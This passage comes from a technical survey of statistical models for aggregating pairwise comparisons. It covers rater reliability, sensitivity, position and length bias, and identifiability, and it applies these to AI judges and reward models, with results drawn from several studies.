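P(k prefers i to j) = (1 − η_k) + (2η_k − 1) σ(s_i − s_j)

For reliabilities above 0.5, this model is equivalent to the guessing model of Aczel and colleagues, with quality q = 2η_k − 1. A rater who reverses one answer in five produces the same probabilities as one who guesses on two in five, so no number of comparisons is enough to tell the two apart.

Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, worked out how much more data reversals make necessary when all answers share one known reliability η. If an item wins a share Y of its comparisons with another, then (Y − (1 − η))/(2η − 1) estimates the share it would have won without reversals. This correction multiplies the sampling error by 1/(2η − 1), so the number of comparisons needed to find the top items grows as 1/(2η − 1)². Compared with having no reversals, that is about 2.8 times as many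 comparisons at a reliability of 0.8, and 25 times as many at 0.6. When η is unknown, their method needs a number of comparisons that grows as 1/(2η − 1)⁴. They leave open whether another method could need fewer.

### Carelessness and poor discrimination

Raters with low reliability and raters with low sensitivity both make mistakes, but on different pairs. The table compares a careless rater, with reliability 0.8, and an imprecise one, with sensitivity 0.5. The last column shows roughly how many answers from the careless rater are needed to separate the two probabilities by two standard errors.

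| Gap | P(better item), reliability 0.8 | P(better item), sensitivity 0.5 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.622 | 3,500 |
| 4 | 0.789 | 0.881 | 80 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.982 | 20 |

A careless rater with reliability η = 0.8 never has more than a 0.8 probability of choosing the better item, however easy the comparison, while an imprecise rater's probability approaches 1. Easy comparisons can therefore distinguish carelessness from poor discrimination. Close comparisons hardly help, because near a gap of zero the curve has slope (2η − 1)/4 for a careless rater and γ/4 for an imprecise one, so a reliability of η = 0.8 looks the same as a sensitivity of γ = 0.6.

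The two models also differ in how they handle an upset. Suppose a rater prefers the worse item at a gap of 8. The size of the derivative of the log-likelihood measures how strongly this answer pulls the two utilities together. It is 0.49 for a rater with sensitivity 0.5 and 0.001 for a rater with reliability 0.8, because under Crowd-BT, almost every upset at that gap is a slip. At a gap of 1, the values are 0.31 and 0.33.

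Jin and colleagues object that treating errors as reversals departs from Thurstone's account, in which noise enters the rater's impression of each item before the comparison. Thurstone's account extends easily to longer rankings, since a rater can sort five noisy impressions as well as two. Crowd-BT has no obvious extension, because a slip might reverse the whole ranking, swap two neighbours or shuffle everything. This is a drawback when raters rank several responses at once. For pairs, however, a wide enough gap between the items overwhelms additive noise of any fixed distribution, so no additive model can describe a rater who gets one easy comparison in five wrong.

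A rater can be both careless and imprecise, which suggests a model with both parameters:

P(k prefers i to j) = η_k σ(γ_k(s_i − s_j)) + (1 − η_k) σ(−γ_k(s_i − s_j))

The probability levels off at η_k when the gap is wide, and its slope is γ_k(2η_k − 1)/4 when the gap is near zero. Very wide pairs therefore determine only the reliability η_k, and very close pairs determine only the product γ_k(2η_k − 1). Estimating both parameters requires each rater to judge both kinds of pair and to share enough items with other raters to establish which gaps are wide. The modeller must also require γ_k to be positive, because changing its sign and replacing η_k with 1 − η_k leaves the formula unchanged. For a rater with a reliability of 0.8, twenty answers on wide pairs estimate that reliability with a standard error of 0.09, so a few dozen answers per rater are hardly enough for two parameters.

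### Fitting Crowd-BT

Chen and colleagues maximise the log-likelihood plus a term that keeps the utilities finite. They imagine a virtual item with a fixed utility s₀, and suppose that a perfect rater has compared every real item with it twice, for one win and one loss. The extra term is

λ Σ [log σ(s_i − s₀) + log σ(s₀ − s_i)]

where λ is the weight of these imaginary results. Suppose that an item's only real result is a win, reported by a perfect rater, over an opponent with utility s₀. The likelihood alone would push its utility to infinity. With λ = 1, the item has two wins and one loss against a utility of s₀, and its estimate is s₀ + ln 2. The virtual item also connects the comparison graph, and its fixed utility removes the freedom to shift all the others by a constant.

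The search alternates between utilities and reliabilities:

1. Set every reliability to 1.
2. Hold the reliabilities fixed and find the best utilities.
3. Hold the utilities fixed and find the best reliability between 0 and 1 for each rater.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.

The first pass through step 2 is a pooled fit. Later passes reduce the weight of raters who often contradict the current ranking, and reverse the answers of those who contradict it most of the time. The objective can have several maxima, so the result can depend on the starting point.

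### Panels with a reversed majority

Changing the sign of every utility and replacing every η_k with 1 − η_k swaps the two terms of the Crowd-BT formula, so their sum stays the same. If s₀ is zero, the virtual item's term does not change either. Even with unlimited data, every solution therefore has a mirror image that fits equally well, in which the ranking is reversed and the reliable raters are labelled as reversed. Starting from reliabilities of 1 selects the solution that agrees with the majority, because the pooled fit follows most of the answers.

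Chen and colleagues simulated the consequences with 100 items and 100 raters. They drew 400 pairs and had ten raters judge each one. In the table, accuracy is the share of item pairs that the fitted ranking puts in the right order. The last column shows fits that started from each rater's score on five trusted pairs, whose right answers were known.

| Average reliability | Pooled fit | Crowd-BT, start at 1 | Crowd-BT, five trusted pairs |
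|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.166 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

At an average reliability of 0.333, Crowd-BT without trusted pairs ordered only 10.9% of pairs correctly. Reversing the ranking would have made 89.1% correct, so the method had recovered the order well but in the wrong direction. A few trusted pairs can correct this because they are needed only to establish which direction is right. The simulation is a favourable case for Crowd-BT because each rater had the same error rate on close pairs as on easy ones.

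Jin and colleagues allow negative sensitivities, which are another way to represent reversed raters. A sensitivity of −1 is equivalent to a reliability of 0. The two representations differ for raters who reverse only some answers, because a negative sensitivity implies almost complete reversal on easy pairs.

Signed sensitivities have the same mirror-image solution. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) used them to learn a reward function from simulated experts who compared sequences of behaviour. The reward started at zero for everything, so the first step was close to a pooled fit. All 200 runs found the right direction with three reliable experts and one reversed expert, but none did with one reliable expert and three reversed ones. In panels of ten, about 99% of runs found the right direction whenever reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, and experts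 who answered at random made little difference. When the reward started at large random values instead, only 36% of runs with three reliable experts and one reversed expert found the right direction, so a reliable majority is not enough if the search starts in the wrong place.

Hosseini and colleagues also simulated an expert who reversed answers only some of the time, with probability 0.25 or 0.5. The fitted sensitivity was near zero or slightly positive. Crowd-BT would treat this expert similarly. The expert's reliability would be 0.75 or 0.5, so the model would give the answers less weight in the first case and none in the second, but would not reverse them.

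A reversed minority can also make the estimated ranking unreliable when data are scarce. Jin and colleagues reran their nine-rater simulation with three raters reversed. When the sensitivities had size 5 for three raters and 0.25 for six, Kendall's tau with the true ranking averaged 0.305 for the pooled fit, 0.712 for Crowd-BT and 0.709 for signed sensitivities. The last two had standard deviations of 0.36 and 0.38 over 100 runs, which suggests that some runs produced a reversed ranking. With four times as many answers, both methods averaged about 0.93 and their standard deviations fell to about 0.02.

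Xu and colleagues argue that models with reversals suit AI judges badly, because these judges are rarely adversarial and differ mainly in how well they detect small differences in quality. This is a good reason not to expect reliabilities near 0, but it does not rule out values between 0.5 and 1, which describe a rater who is usually honest but sometimes guesses. Comparisons between items of very different quality would show whether a given AI judge fits this description, because its accuracy would stay below 100% even on those pairs.

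### Reading difficulty and face ages

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on the reading-difficulty data that Jin and colleagues later reused. The documents had known grade levels from 1 to 12. Each rater could give up to 40 answers and gave about 20 on average. With each method at its best λ, the pooled fit ordered 68.2% of document pairs correctly, a model with a separate noise variance for each rater 68.6%, and Crowd-BT 69.8%. Crowd-BT was ahead at all five values of λ they tried.

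About half of the raters had an estimated reliability close to 1. They may still have given a few wrong answers among twenty, because Bradley-Terry noise can account for that many.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, repeated the comparison on a slightly smaller version of the data and on 250,249 judgements of which of two faces is older.

| Method | Reading difficulty | Face age |
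|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | 68.04% | 79.01% |
| Crowd-BT | 70.02% | 79.17% |
| Sensitivities (Jin and colleagues) | 69.53% | 79.20% |

Accounting for raters helps with reading difficulty, but neither dataset gives a strong reason to prefer reversals over sensitivities. The gains on face ages are tiny, probably because the dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed test pairs with large age differences. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers and reversed raters, who together made up as much as 44% of the panel, the pooled fit became much worse. Models with signed sensitivities held up best, followed by Crowd-BT.

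They also criticise Crowd-BT for needing trusted data to set its initial reliabilities. It needs such data only if most raters are bad. In ordinary cases, Chen and colleagues recommend starting the reliabilities at 1, as they did with the reading data.

### Choosing the next rater and pair

Reliability estimates can also guide data collection. Chen and colleagues give each utility a normal prior and each reliability a beta prior, a distribution over values between 0 and 1. Before requesting each answer, they compute how much they expect it to change these distributions for every combination of a rater and a pair, and choose the combination with the largest expected change. A weight controls how much learning about the rater counts relative to learning about the items. With a weight of zero, the method can keep sending questions to bad raters, and in one simulation its accuracy declined as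 it collected more answers.

On the reading data, the best accuracy with all 12,728 comparisons was 68.4%. The table shows how many comparisons it took to reach a given share of that accuracy.

| Share of best accuracy | Weight 0 | Weight 5 | Weight 20 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 450 | 850 | 2,150 |
| 95% | 700 | 850 | 2,450 | 5,350 |
| 98% | 1,850 | 1,400 | 3,650 | 7,250 |

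Chen and colleagues emphasise that 400 comparisons, about 3% of the data, gave 90% of the best accuracy. But that accuracy is only 61.6%, and a random ranking would score 50%. The 98% row is more informative, because active choice reached that level (67.1% accuracy) with about a fifth as many comparisons as random choice.

### Test questions for rater effort

Paid human raters may be inattentive, so a common check is to mix in test questions with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a rater's effort in two ways. In the first, effort is the probability that the rater answers carefully instead of tossing a coin, which equals 2η − 1, where η is the rater's reliability. In the second, effort multiplies the utility gap, as sensitivity does. In both, effort ranges from 0 for random answers to 1 for full commitment.

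They conclude that a test question should have a certain answer and should look like the other questions. If thoughtful people split evenly on a question, a wrong answer isn't evidence of low effort. If raters can recognise the test questions, they can make an effort only on those. Liu and colleagues choose test pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. In most of the six preference datasets they checked, the model's choice matched the recorded label for over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

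In one experiment, 90 people chose the safer of two chatbot responses. Each person answered seven ordinary questions with fairly clear answers and two test questions, and earned a bonus worth half the base payment for getting both test questions right. For half of the participants, the test questions looked like the others. The other half saw the same test questions with an added line stating which response to select.

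| Test questions | Accuracy on other questions, passed | Accuracy on other questions, failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appearance | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

With either kind of test question, people who failed the test were also less accurate elsewhere, as expected if some raters are careless throughout. The accuracy gap between those who passed and those who failed was 11 points with the ordinary-looking questions and 7 with the instructed ones. With 45 people in each half and seven questions per person, the difference between those gaps could easily be chance.

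Two test questions also give little evidence about an individual rater. If the gap is 8, the probability of getting both right is 0.64 for a rater with reliability 0.8 and 0.96 for a rater with sensitivity 0.5. With ten questions, the probabilities of a perfect score are 0.11 and 0.83. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred test questions. They also show that payment rules can change the effort they are meant to measure, because as the number of test questions grows, a rater who wants the bonus can reduce effort to just meet the standard.

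## Raters who favour a position, a length or a style

Careless and imprecise raters make errors that favour no particular kind of item. Many raters also have consistent biases, such as giving low marks, preferring the answer they see first, or preferring long and neatly formatted text. Comparisons cancel out a rater's general harshness and can be used to measure a preference for one position. A preference for length that all raters share is much harder to detect, because the comparisons look exactly as they would if longer answers were better.

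### Severity and thresholds

On a rating scale, a strict rater gives lower marks than a lenient one to the same work. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, handle this with the many-facet Rasch model, which subtracts a severity α_k from the quality of everything that rater k marks. When one rater compares two items, the severity cancels:

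(s_i − α_k) − (s_j − α_k) = s_i − s_j

The pairwise model therefore has no severity parameter, and severity cannot be estimated from comparisons. This is a considerable advantage with AI judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, the judges' severities on one set of essays spread over 26% of the score range under one version of the rubric, while two trained human raters differed by 1% or less. Severity cancels only if the same rater judges both items. If someone builds a comparison from one rater's mark for the first item and another's for the second, the difference in severity remains.

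Something like severity returns when raters may also answer "about the same" or "much better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, model such graded answers with thresholds on the gap. If z is the answer, with higher values for a stronger preference for the first item, then

P(z ≤ l) = σ(ζ_l − (s_i − s_j))

where ζ_l is the boundary between answer l and the next one up. They learn one set of thresholds for all annotators, but raters may differ in how large a gap they require before they call one item better. Suppose that rater k answers "about the same" whenever the noisy gap lies between −t_k and t_k. For two equally good items, the probability of this answer is 2σ(t_k) − 1, which is 0.24 for a threshold of 0.5 and 0.64 for a threshold of 1.5. Two raters with these thresholds could agree completely about the utilities.

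Rater-specific thresholds can capture this difference, and they are largely identified. Subtracting the log-odds of answering at or below one level from the log-odds for another gives the difference between the two thresholds, whatever the gap is. Many answers from one rater on a single pair would therefore show how far apart that rater's thresholds are. Their common level is harder to interpret, because raising all of them by the same amount has the same effect as a position bias towards the second item.

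Afsharrad and colleagues compared free thresholds with symmetric ones, which rule out such a pull. The symmetric version had the higher average score in ten of twelve comparisons on reward-model benchmarks, so the extra freedom seldom helped. They also found that the model's accuracy hardly changed even when they shifted every training label by one level, which they attribute to the thresholds adjusting to the shift. These thresholds apply only to the gap between two items, so they do not show whether either item is good.

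### Position bias

Adding position bias and feature bias to the logistic model with sensitivities gives the following log-odds that rater k prefers item i, which comes first, to item j:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = γ_k(s_i − s_j) + κ_k + c_k(x_i − x_j)

Here x_i is the amount of some feature in item i, such as its length. The position bias κ_k is positive for a rater who favours the first item, and the feature bias c_k is positive for a rater who rewards the feature. With a position bias of 1, a rater picks the first of two otherwise equal items with probability 0.731. If one item is better by 1 and this rater's sensitivity is 1, the rater picks the better item with probability 0.881 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second.

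Showing a pair to rater k in both orders separates the effect of position from all other effects. The log-odds in favour of item i are A + κ_k when i comes first and A − κ_k when it comes second, where κ_k is the effect of position and A is the sum of the other effects. Half the difference between the two log-odds is κ_k, and half their sum is A.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that position bias is identifiable even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose judge k sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. Adding the three log-odds in favour of the first item cancels the utilities and leaves 3κ_k. In general, the comparison graph must be connected and contain a loop around which the position terms do not cancel, the shortest being a pair shown in both orders.

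The condition fails when one group of items always comes first and another always second. This can easily happen if a developer puts the new system's answer before the old system's in every comparison. A model without position bias then gives the same probabilities if it adds κ_k to the utility of every new answer.

Less extreme imbalances can also distort a ranking if the model ignores position. In MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbots, Katoch and colleagues estimated a slight average bias towards the second answer (−0.165). This bias helped claude-v1, which appeared second far more often than first, and hurt llama-13b, which had the opposite imbalance.

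Some AI judges have much stronger biases. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports estimates on SummEval of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs when the order changed. In 794 of them it chose whichever item came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first both times.

These numbers depend on more than the judge. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, estimated a position bias of +0.05 for Claude-Haiku-4.5 on short factual answers. The task, prompts and statistical methods all differed, but it would clearly be unsafe to use a position bias estimated in one setting to correct a judge's answers in another.

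### Order and estimated sensitivity

A common precaution against position bias is to ask each question in both orders and average the answers. This removes the advantage of coming first, but *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bias still lowers the estimate of a rater's sensitivity.

Take a rater with sensitivity γ, position bias κ and no feature bias. Averaged over both orders, the probability of choosing an item that is better by Δ is

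m(Δ) = ½[σ(γΔ + κ) + σ(γΔ − κ)]

At a gap of zero this is one half, as it should be. Let p = σ(κ) be the chance of choosing the first of two equally good items. Since the logistic function has slope p(1 − p) at that point, m(Δ) rises with slope γp(1 − p). A rater with sensitivity γ′ and no position bias would have a slope of γ′/4. Setting the two slopes equal gives

γ′ = 4p(1 − p)γ = (1 − D²)γ

where D = 2p − 1 is the rater's net preference for the first position. A rater who takes the first of two equally good items 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so a model without a position term estimates only 36% of the true sensitivity when the gaps are small.

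A rater with such a position bias deserves less weight. Near a gap of zero, one answer carries information γ²p(1 − p), which is 36% of what an unbiased rater with the same sensitivity would provide. But the model without a position term weights the rater by the square of the lowered sensitivity, which is also 36% of its true value, and so reduces the weight to about 13%.

Cai and colleagues point out that averaged answers also stop following the Bradley-Terry model. With a position bias of 2 and a sensitivity of 1, the averaged probability is 0.611 at a gap of 1 and 0.741 at a gap of 2. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.611, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C with probability 0.711 rather than 0.741, so no utilities fit all three probabilities exactly.

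Liu, Liu and colleagues reanalysed the 65,208 judgments that Xu, Tan and colleagues had used to estimate the sensitivities of AI judges. They found that the distilled DeepSeek model, which had seemed close to guessing, was choosing by position. Given the same two responses in both orders, it chose the one shown first in more than 99% of judgments. Its sensitivity on new questions, corrected for position, was zero.

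Including position in the model raised the estimated sensitivity of most other judges. The researchers estimated position biases on 594 questions and then refitted sensitivities on 198 others. Sensitivity rose for 14 of the 15 judges with usable estimates, and Llama-4-Scout's rose from 0.36 to 0.67. The size of the change closely followed the 1 − D² formula, with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the predicted and observed ratios.

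Averaging both orders, as Qian and colleagues did before fitting BT-σ, reduced Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity to 54% of its corrected value. The median among the 15 judges was 93%, so the distortion is serious mainly for judges with a strong position bias.

On four datasets, position terms reduced the log loss on new data by 14% to 23%, while length terms alone reduced it by 1% or less. Log loss is the average of −ln of the model's probability for the actual answer. Better predictions of the judges' answers don't necessarily improve the ranking much. On MT-Bench, the correction moved GPT-4 above claude-v1, as in the human votes, but the other four chatbots were already in the same order as in those votes.

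### Why comparisons cannot identify a feature bias

Position is separable from utility because an item can change places while its utility stays the same. A finished text cannot change its length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues show what follows when each item has its own free utility and a fixed amount of the feature. Take one rater with sensitivity 1, choose any number δ, and let

s′_i = s_i + δx_i and c′ = c − δ

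The new log-odds are

s′_i − s′_j + c′(x_i − x_j) + κ
= s_i − s_j + δ(x_i − x_j) + (c − δ)(x_i − x_j) + κ
= s_i − s_j + c(x_i − x_j) + κ

These log-odds are the same as before, so no probability has changed. For example, suppose a long answer and a short one are equally good and the rater has a length bias of 1, with x equal to 1 for the long answer and 0 for the short one. The rater would choose each answer with the same probability if the long answer were better by 1 and the rater had no bias. Comparisons identify only the apparent utility, s_i + cx_i.

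When raters favour length, a model without a length term estimates each item's apparent utility, which is its real utility plus the length bias times its length. The model therefore ranks a long item above a better short one whenever the length bias times the difference in length exceeds the difference in real utility. More comparisons make the estimates more precise but don't correct the ranking.

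Xu, Zeng and colleagues also checked the result numerically. They collected comparisons from four AI judges on 48 pools of answers, fixed the feature bias at various values, and refitted the utilities each time. In every pool, the maximum log-likelihood stayed the same to four decimal places. The largest pools, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, were no more informative about the bias. Both findings follow from the proof. They acknowledge that psychometricians have long known results of this kind, and say they aim to show that this one applies to debiasing AI judges.

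Chatbot leaderboards are a partial exception. Each item is a whole chatbot whose answers vary in length from prompt to prompt, so the data do determine a length coefficient. Katoch and colleagues estimate it at 0.163 on MT-Bench, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268, and conclude that judges prefer longer responses regardless of content. That conclusion assumes that a chatbot's longer answers tend to be no better than its shorter ones. The model gives each chatbot a single ability, so the length coefficient would include any such difference in quality.

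### Several raters

Raters who share the same utilities but differ in feature bias provide some additional information. Suppose first that all sensitivities are 1, and that two sets of parameters give the same probability for every rater, pair and order. Position bias cancels between the two sets, which leaves

s_i − s_j + c_k(x_i − x_j) = s′_i − s′_j + c′_k(x_i − x_j)

Rearranging gives

(s′_i − s′_j) − (s_i − s_j) = (c_k − c′_k)(x_i − x_j)

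The left side does not depend on the rater, so for any pair that differs in the feature, c_k − c′_k must be the same number δ for every rater. The differences between raters' feature biases are identified, but a constant added to all of them can be absorbed into the utilities.

If two raters have length biases of 0.5 and 1.1, the data show only that the second rewards length by 0.6 more than the first. The same data would arise from biases of 0 and 0.6, or of −0.6 and 0, where a negative bias penalises length. At least one rater must be biased, but the comparisons don't show which.

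Unequal sensitivities alter this. Moving δx_i into the utilities now changes rater k's log-odds by γ_kδ(x_i − x_j), so the compensating change has to be larger for more sensitive raters:

s′_i = s_i + δx_i and c′_k = c_k − γ_kδ

The difference c_k − c_m between two raters is no longer identified, because it changes by δ(γ_k − γ_m). Dividing by each rater's sensitivity γ_k solves this, because the ratio c_k/γ_k falls by the same δ for every rater. This ratio is the utility of one unit of the feature to rater k. Differences between raters' ratios are identified, up to the arbitrary unit of utility, as long as the utilities are not a linear function of the feature.

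Suppose one rater has sensitivity 1 and length bias 0.5, and another has sensitivity 2 and length bias 1. Each rater's ratio of bias to sensitivity is 0.5, so choosing δ = 0.5 removes both biases. Longer items may therefore be better, with the two raters responding to that quality with different precision. If the raters had equal sensitivities, the same two length biases would prove that at least one of them was biased.

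Knowing one rater's feature bias would fix δ for the whole panel. Liu, Liu and colleagues give an example with AI judges that may favour models from their own family. Suppose there are two families, each with one judge and one candidate, and both judges' log-odds are zero in both orders. The candidates may be equally good and the judges fair. Or the first candidate may be better by 1, while its own family's judge marks it down by 1 and the other judge favours its own candidate by 1. A judge from a third family would distinguish the two cases by choosing the first candidate half of the time in the first case and 73.1% of the time in the second. This works only if the third judge is neutral between the two families.

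### How a prior determines the debiased answer

Many combinations of utilities and feature bias fit the data equally well. Software for fitting these models still returns a single estimate of the bias, along with "debiased" utilities, because it uses a prior, or equivalently a penalty, to keep the parameters small. Among the combinations that fit equally well, it returns the one with the highest prior probability.

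Xu, Zeng and colleagues work out which one that is for a single rater. Let φ_i be the apparent utility, and suppose that the data have determined it. Give each utility a normal prior with variance 1/λ and the feature bias a normal prior with variance τ². With φ and x both centred on their means, the best c minimises

(λ/2) Σ(φ_i − cx_i)² + c²/(2τ²)

This is a regression of apparent utility on the feature, with a small penalty. Its solution is

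c = λN Cov(φ, x)/(λN Var(x) + 1/τ²)

where N is the number of items. In their main setting there are 30 items, about half of them elaborate and half terse, with λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1. If the elaborate items have an apparent utility 1 higher on average, the formula gives c = 7.5/7.6, or 0.99. The method attributes practically the whole difference to bias, and it would do so even if the elaborate answers really were better.

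The correction therefore assumes that true quality is unrelated to the feature. In simulations, Xu, Zeng and colleagues measured how many of the truly best items each method found. Correcting helped less as the correlation between quality and the feature rose, and eventually did harm. The turning point was a correlation of 0.22 when the true bias was weak (0.5) and 0.60 when it was strong (3), because a strong bias does more damage if left uncorrected. With only 15 items, the turning point was also 0.22. These figures are not thresholds for deciding when to correct on a new task, because estimating the correlation requires some trusted measure of quality.

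### Results with AI judges

Xu, Zeng and colleagues then tested fifteen AI judges on material designed to make the assumption true. Each item was a short overview of the Moon made of six true or false statements, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. The researchers added an authoritative-sounding but empty clause after each statement in half of the items, which they chose almost independently of quality. Each pool had 30 items, of which five were fully correct, and the judges compared every pair in both orders. The table gives the share of those five that each method placed in its top five.

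| Judge | Elaboration bias | Position bias | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 1.45 | 1.08 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 1.32 | −1.30 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1.00 | −2.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | −0.84 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
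| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 0.05 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | −0.50 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | −0.98 | 1.74 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The remaining five judges found all five items with either method. Correction helped the cheaper judges most and made no difference to the strongest ones, though some of those had only one or two pools. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen, which had ten pools each, were statistically significant. Claude-Opus-4.8 ranked the items perfectly despite a clear position bias, because showing every pair in both orders gave no item an advantage.

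A simpler method, regressing the uncorrected scores on length and keeping the residuals, did as well as the full model. It also raised the average for the five most biased judges from 0.61 to 0.85. This is unsurprising, because the prior performs nearly the same regression. Asking in both orders and taking a majority vote left the average at 0.61, because it does not correct for elaboration.

Correcting for length had mixed results on real texts. On SummEval, where people tended to give longer summaries higher scores, the correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, the share of top answers found fell from 0.58 to 0.52. LLMBar includes pairs in which the worse answer is superficially attractive. On one subset of such pairs, correcting for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the right answers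 from 0.58 to 0.86. But the researchers used right answers to fit this correction, so although the result shows that length was misleading the judge, it doesn't show that comparisons alone could have revealed this.

Correcting for bias can also make results worse when a rater has none. For a simulated judge with no bias, correction lowered the share of top items found from 0.86 to 0.79.

### Checking against trusted labels

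A few trusted comparisons can indicate whether to correct for a rater's bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues propose fitting the model with and without the feature term, and using the corrected ranking only if it agrees with the trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. They tested this rule with five judges and 60 pools, drawing a new set of labels 100 times for each pool.

| Trusted labels | Correction used where it helps | Correction used where it harms |
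|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 of 6,000 decisions in all |
| 10 | 34% | none |
| 20 | 49% | none |
| 40 | 59% | none |

The rule rarely did harm, although zero failures in 60 pools could still mean a failure rate of up to 6%. It often missed a useful correction. In pools where correction was justified, the rule found 76% of the top items with 40 labels, while correcting every time found 85%. Forty labels from a strong judge cost about ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons for one pool, so the check is economical mainly when the same decision can be reused across many pools.

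The labels used for the check must also come from someone without the bias in question. If the trusted judge shares the cheap judge's preference for elaborate answers, the trusted labels will agree best with the uncorrected ranking, and the check will leave the bias in place.

### Two renderings of the same content

A change in the design of the comparisons can identify feature bias without trusted labels. Xu, Zeng and colleagues wrote each content in a terse and an elaborate version and gave both versions the same utility in the model. When a judge compares the two versions, with the elaborate one first, the utilities cancel and the log-odds are

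c(x_elaborate − x_terse) + κ

Reversing the order changes κ to −κ in the expression, so the two orders together determine both biases. The replacement that made c unidentifiable no longer works, because it would have to raise one utility by two different amounts.

Moving c by up to 1 from its best value changed the log-likelihood by as much as 10.8 with 8 contents and 172.7 with 40. When the researchers fitted the same answers with a separate utility for each version, the change was again zero. So the information about c comes from knowing that two items have the same utility.

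This knowledge is an assumption about content. Empty clauses add nothing to an overview of the Moon, but a longer explanation may be clearer, and the model would then count a legitimate preference as bias. If the assumption holds and all raters share the same utilities, only one rater needs to judge paired versions. Those judgments determine δ, and ordinary comparisons then determine the other raters' feature biases.

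In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers ran a similar check with human raters. They regenerated the worse output in each of 300 pairs to reverse which output was longer, and returning annotators judged the new pairs. This breaks the link between length and quality, but it doesn't hold utility exactly fixed, because regenerating a text can change more than its length.

### Reward models

A reward model does not give each response a free utility, so the proof does not apply to it directly. The argument needs only that the scores can absorb the feature, however. Write r(y) for the score of response y, leaving out the prompt, and ℓ(y) for its length. Suppose a developer adds a length term to the usual formula:

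ln(p/(1 − p)) = r(y₁) − r(y₂) + c(ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂))

If the network can represent both r(y) and r(y) + δℓ(y), adding δℓ(y) to the score and subtracting δ from c changes no probability. A large network that reads the whole response can almost certainly represent its approximate length. Even unlimited data would then not identify c, and the penalty, the starting point and the training procedure would determine how much of the preference for length ends up in the score.

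Restricting the score can identify c. If the score is a linear function of a few measured characteristics, and length is not a linear combination of them, the data determine a length coefficient. That coefficient will include the effect of any merit that goes with length but is missing from the characteristics, such as a fuller account of the evidence. A developer could also force the score to be uncorrelated with length, but this is the same assumption as in the prior for free utilities. Paired renderings would help only if the developer required the network to score both versions equally, since otherwise it could learn to score the longer one higher.

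Position bias is easier to handle, because a network that scores each response separately isn't given the order in which the rater saw them. If the order was random, similar pairs will have appeared in both orders, so κ_k is identified even though each pair has only one label.

If annotators have equal sensitivities and each has judged enough similar material, fitting a reward model with a separate length coefficient for each annotator could show that one values length more than another, but not whether the first values it too much or the second too little.

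## Raters with utilities of their own

Raters may disagree about much more than length, and a model with one sensitivity per rater cannot represent this. With positive sensitivities, every rater picks the item with the higher utility more than half the time, and a negative sensitivity reverses the rater's preference on every pair. Feature bias lets raters rank items differently, but only because of a feature the modeller has chosen to measure.

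The most general remedy is to give rater k a separate utility S_ki for each item i:

P(k prefers i to j) = σ(S_ki − S_kj)

The utilities form a table S with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Each rater has a separate Bradley-Terry model, so a row is identified, up to a constant, if that rater's comparison graph is connected. For the dataset of 18 judges and 45 chatbots that Xu and colleagues collected, this model has 18 × 44 = 792 free parameters, while a model with a single set of utilities and 18 sensitivities has 61.

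### Consensus and disagreement

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, propose a model between these extremes. They write the table as

S = γμᵀ + UVᵀ

or, for a single entry,

S_ki = γ_k μ_i + Σ_l U_kl V_il

Here μ_i is the consensus utility of item i, and γ_k is rater k's sensitivity to the consensus. The sum describes disagreement, where V_il is the amount of a hidden trait l in item i and U_kl is how much more rater k likes that trait than the average rater does. A trait works like the feature in a feature bias, except that the model estimates it from the comparisons. The modeller chooses the number of traits, usually by checking predictions on held-out data. The model reduces to the one with sensitivities alone if there are no traits. With one trait, the full model has 120 free values for the 18 judges and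 45 chatbots.

Many combinations of γ, μ, U and V produce the same table, so Yu and colleagues add constraints that select one of them:

- The consensus utilities sum to zero over the items, and so do the amounts of each trait. This removes the usual freedom to shift utilities by a constant.
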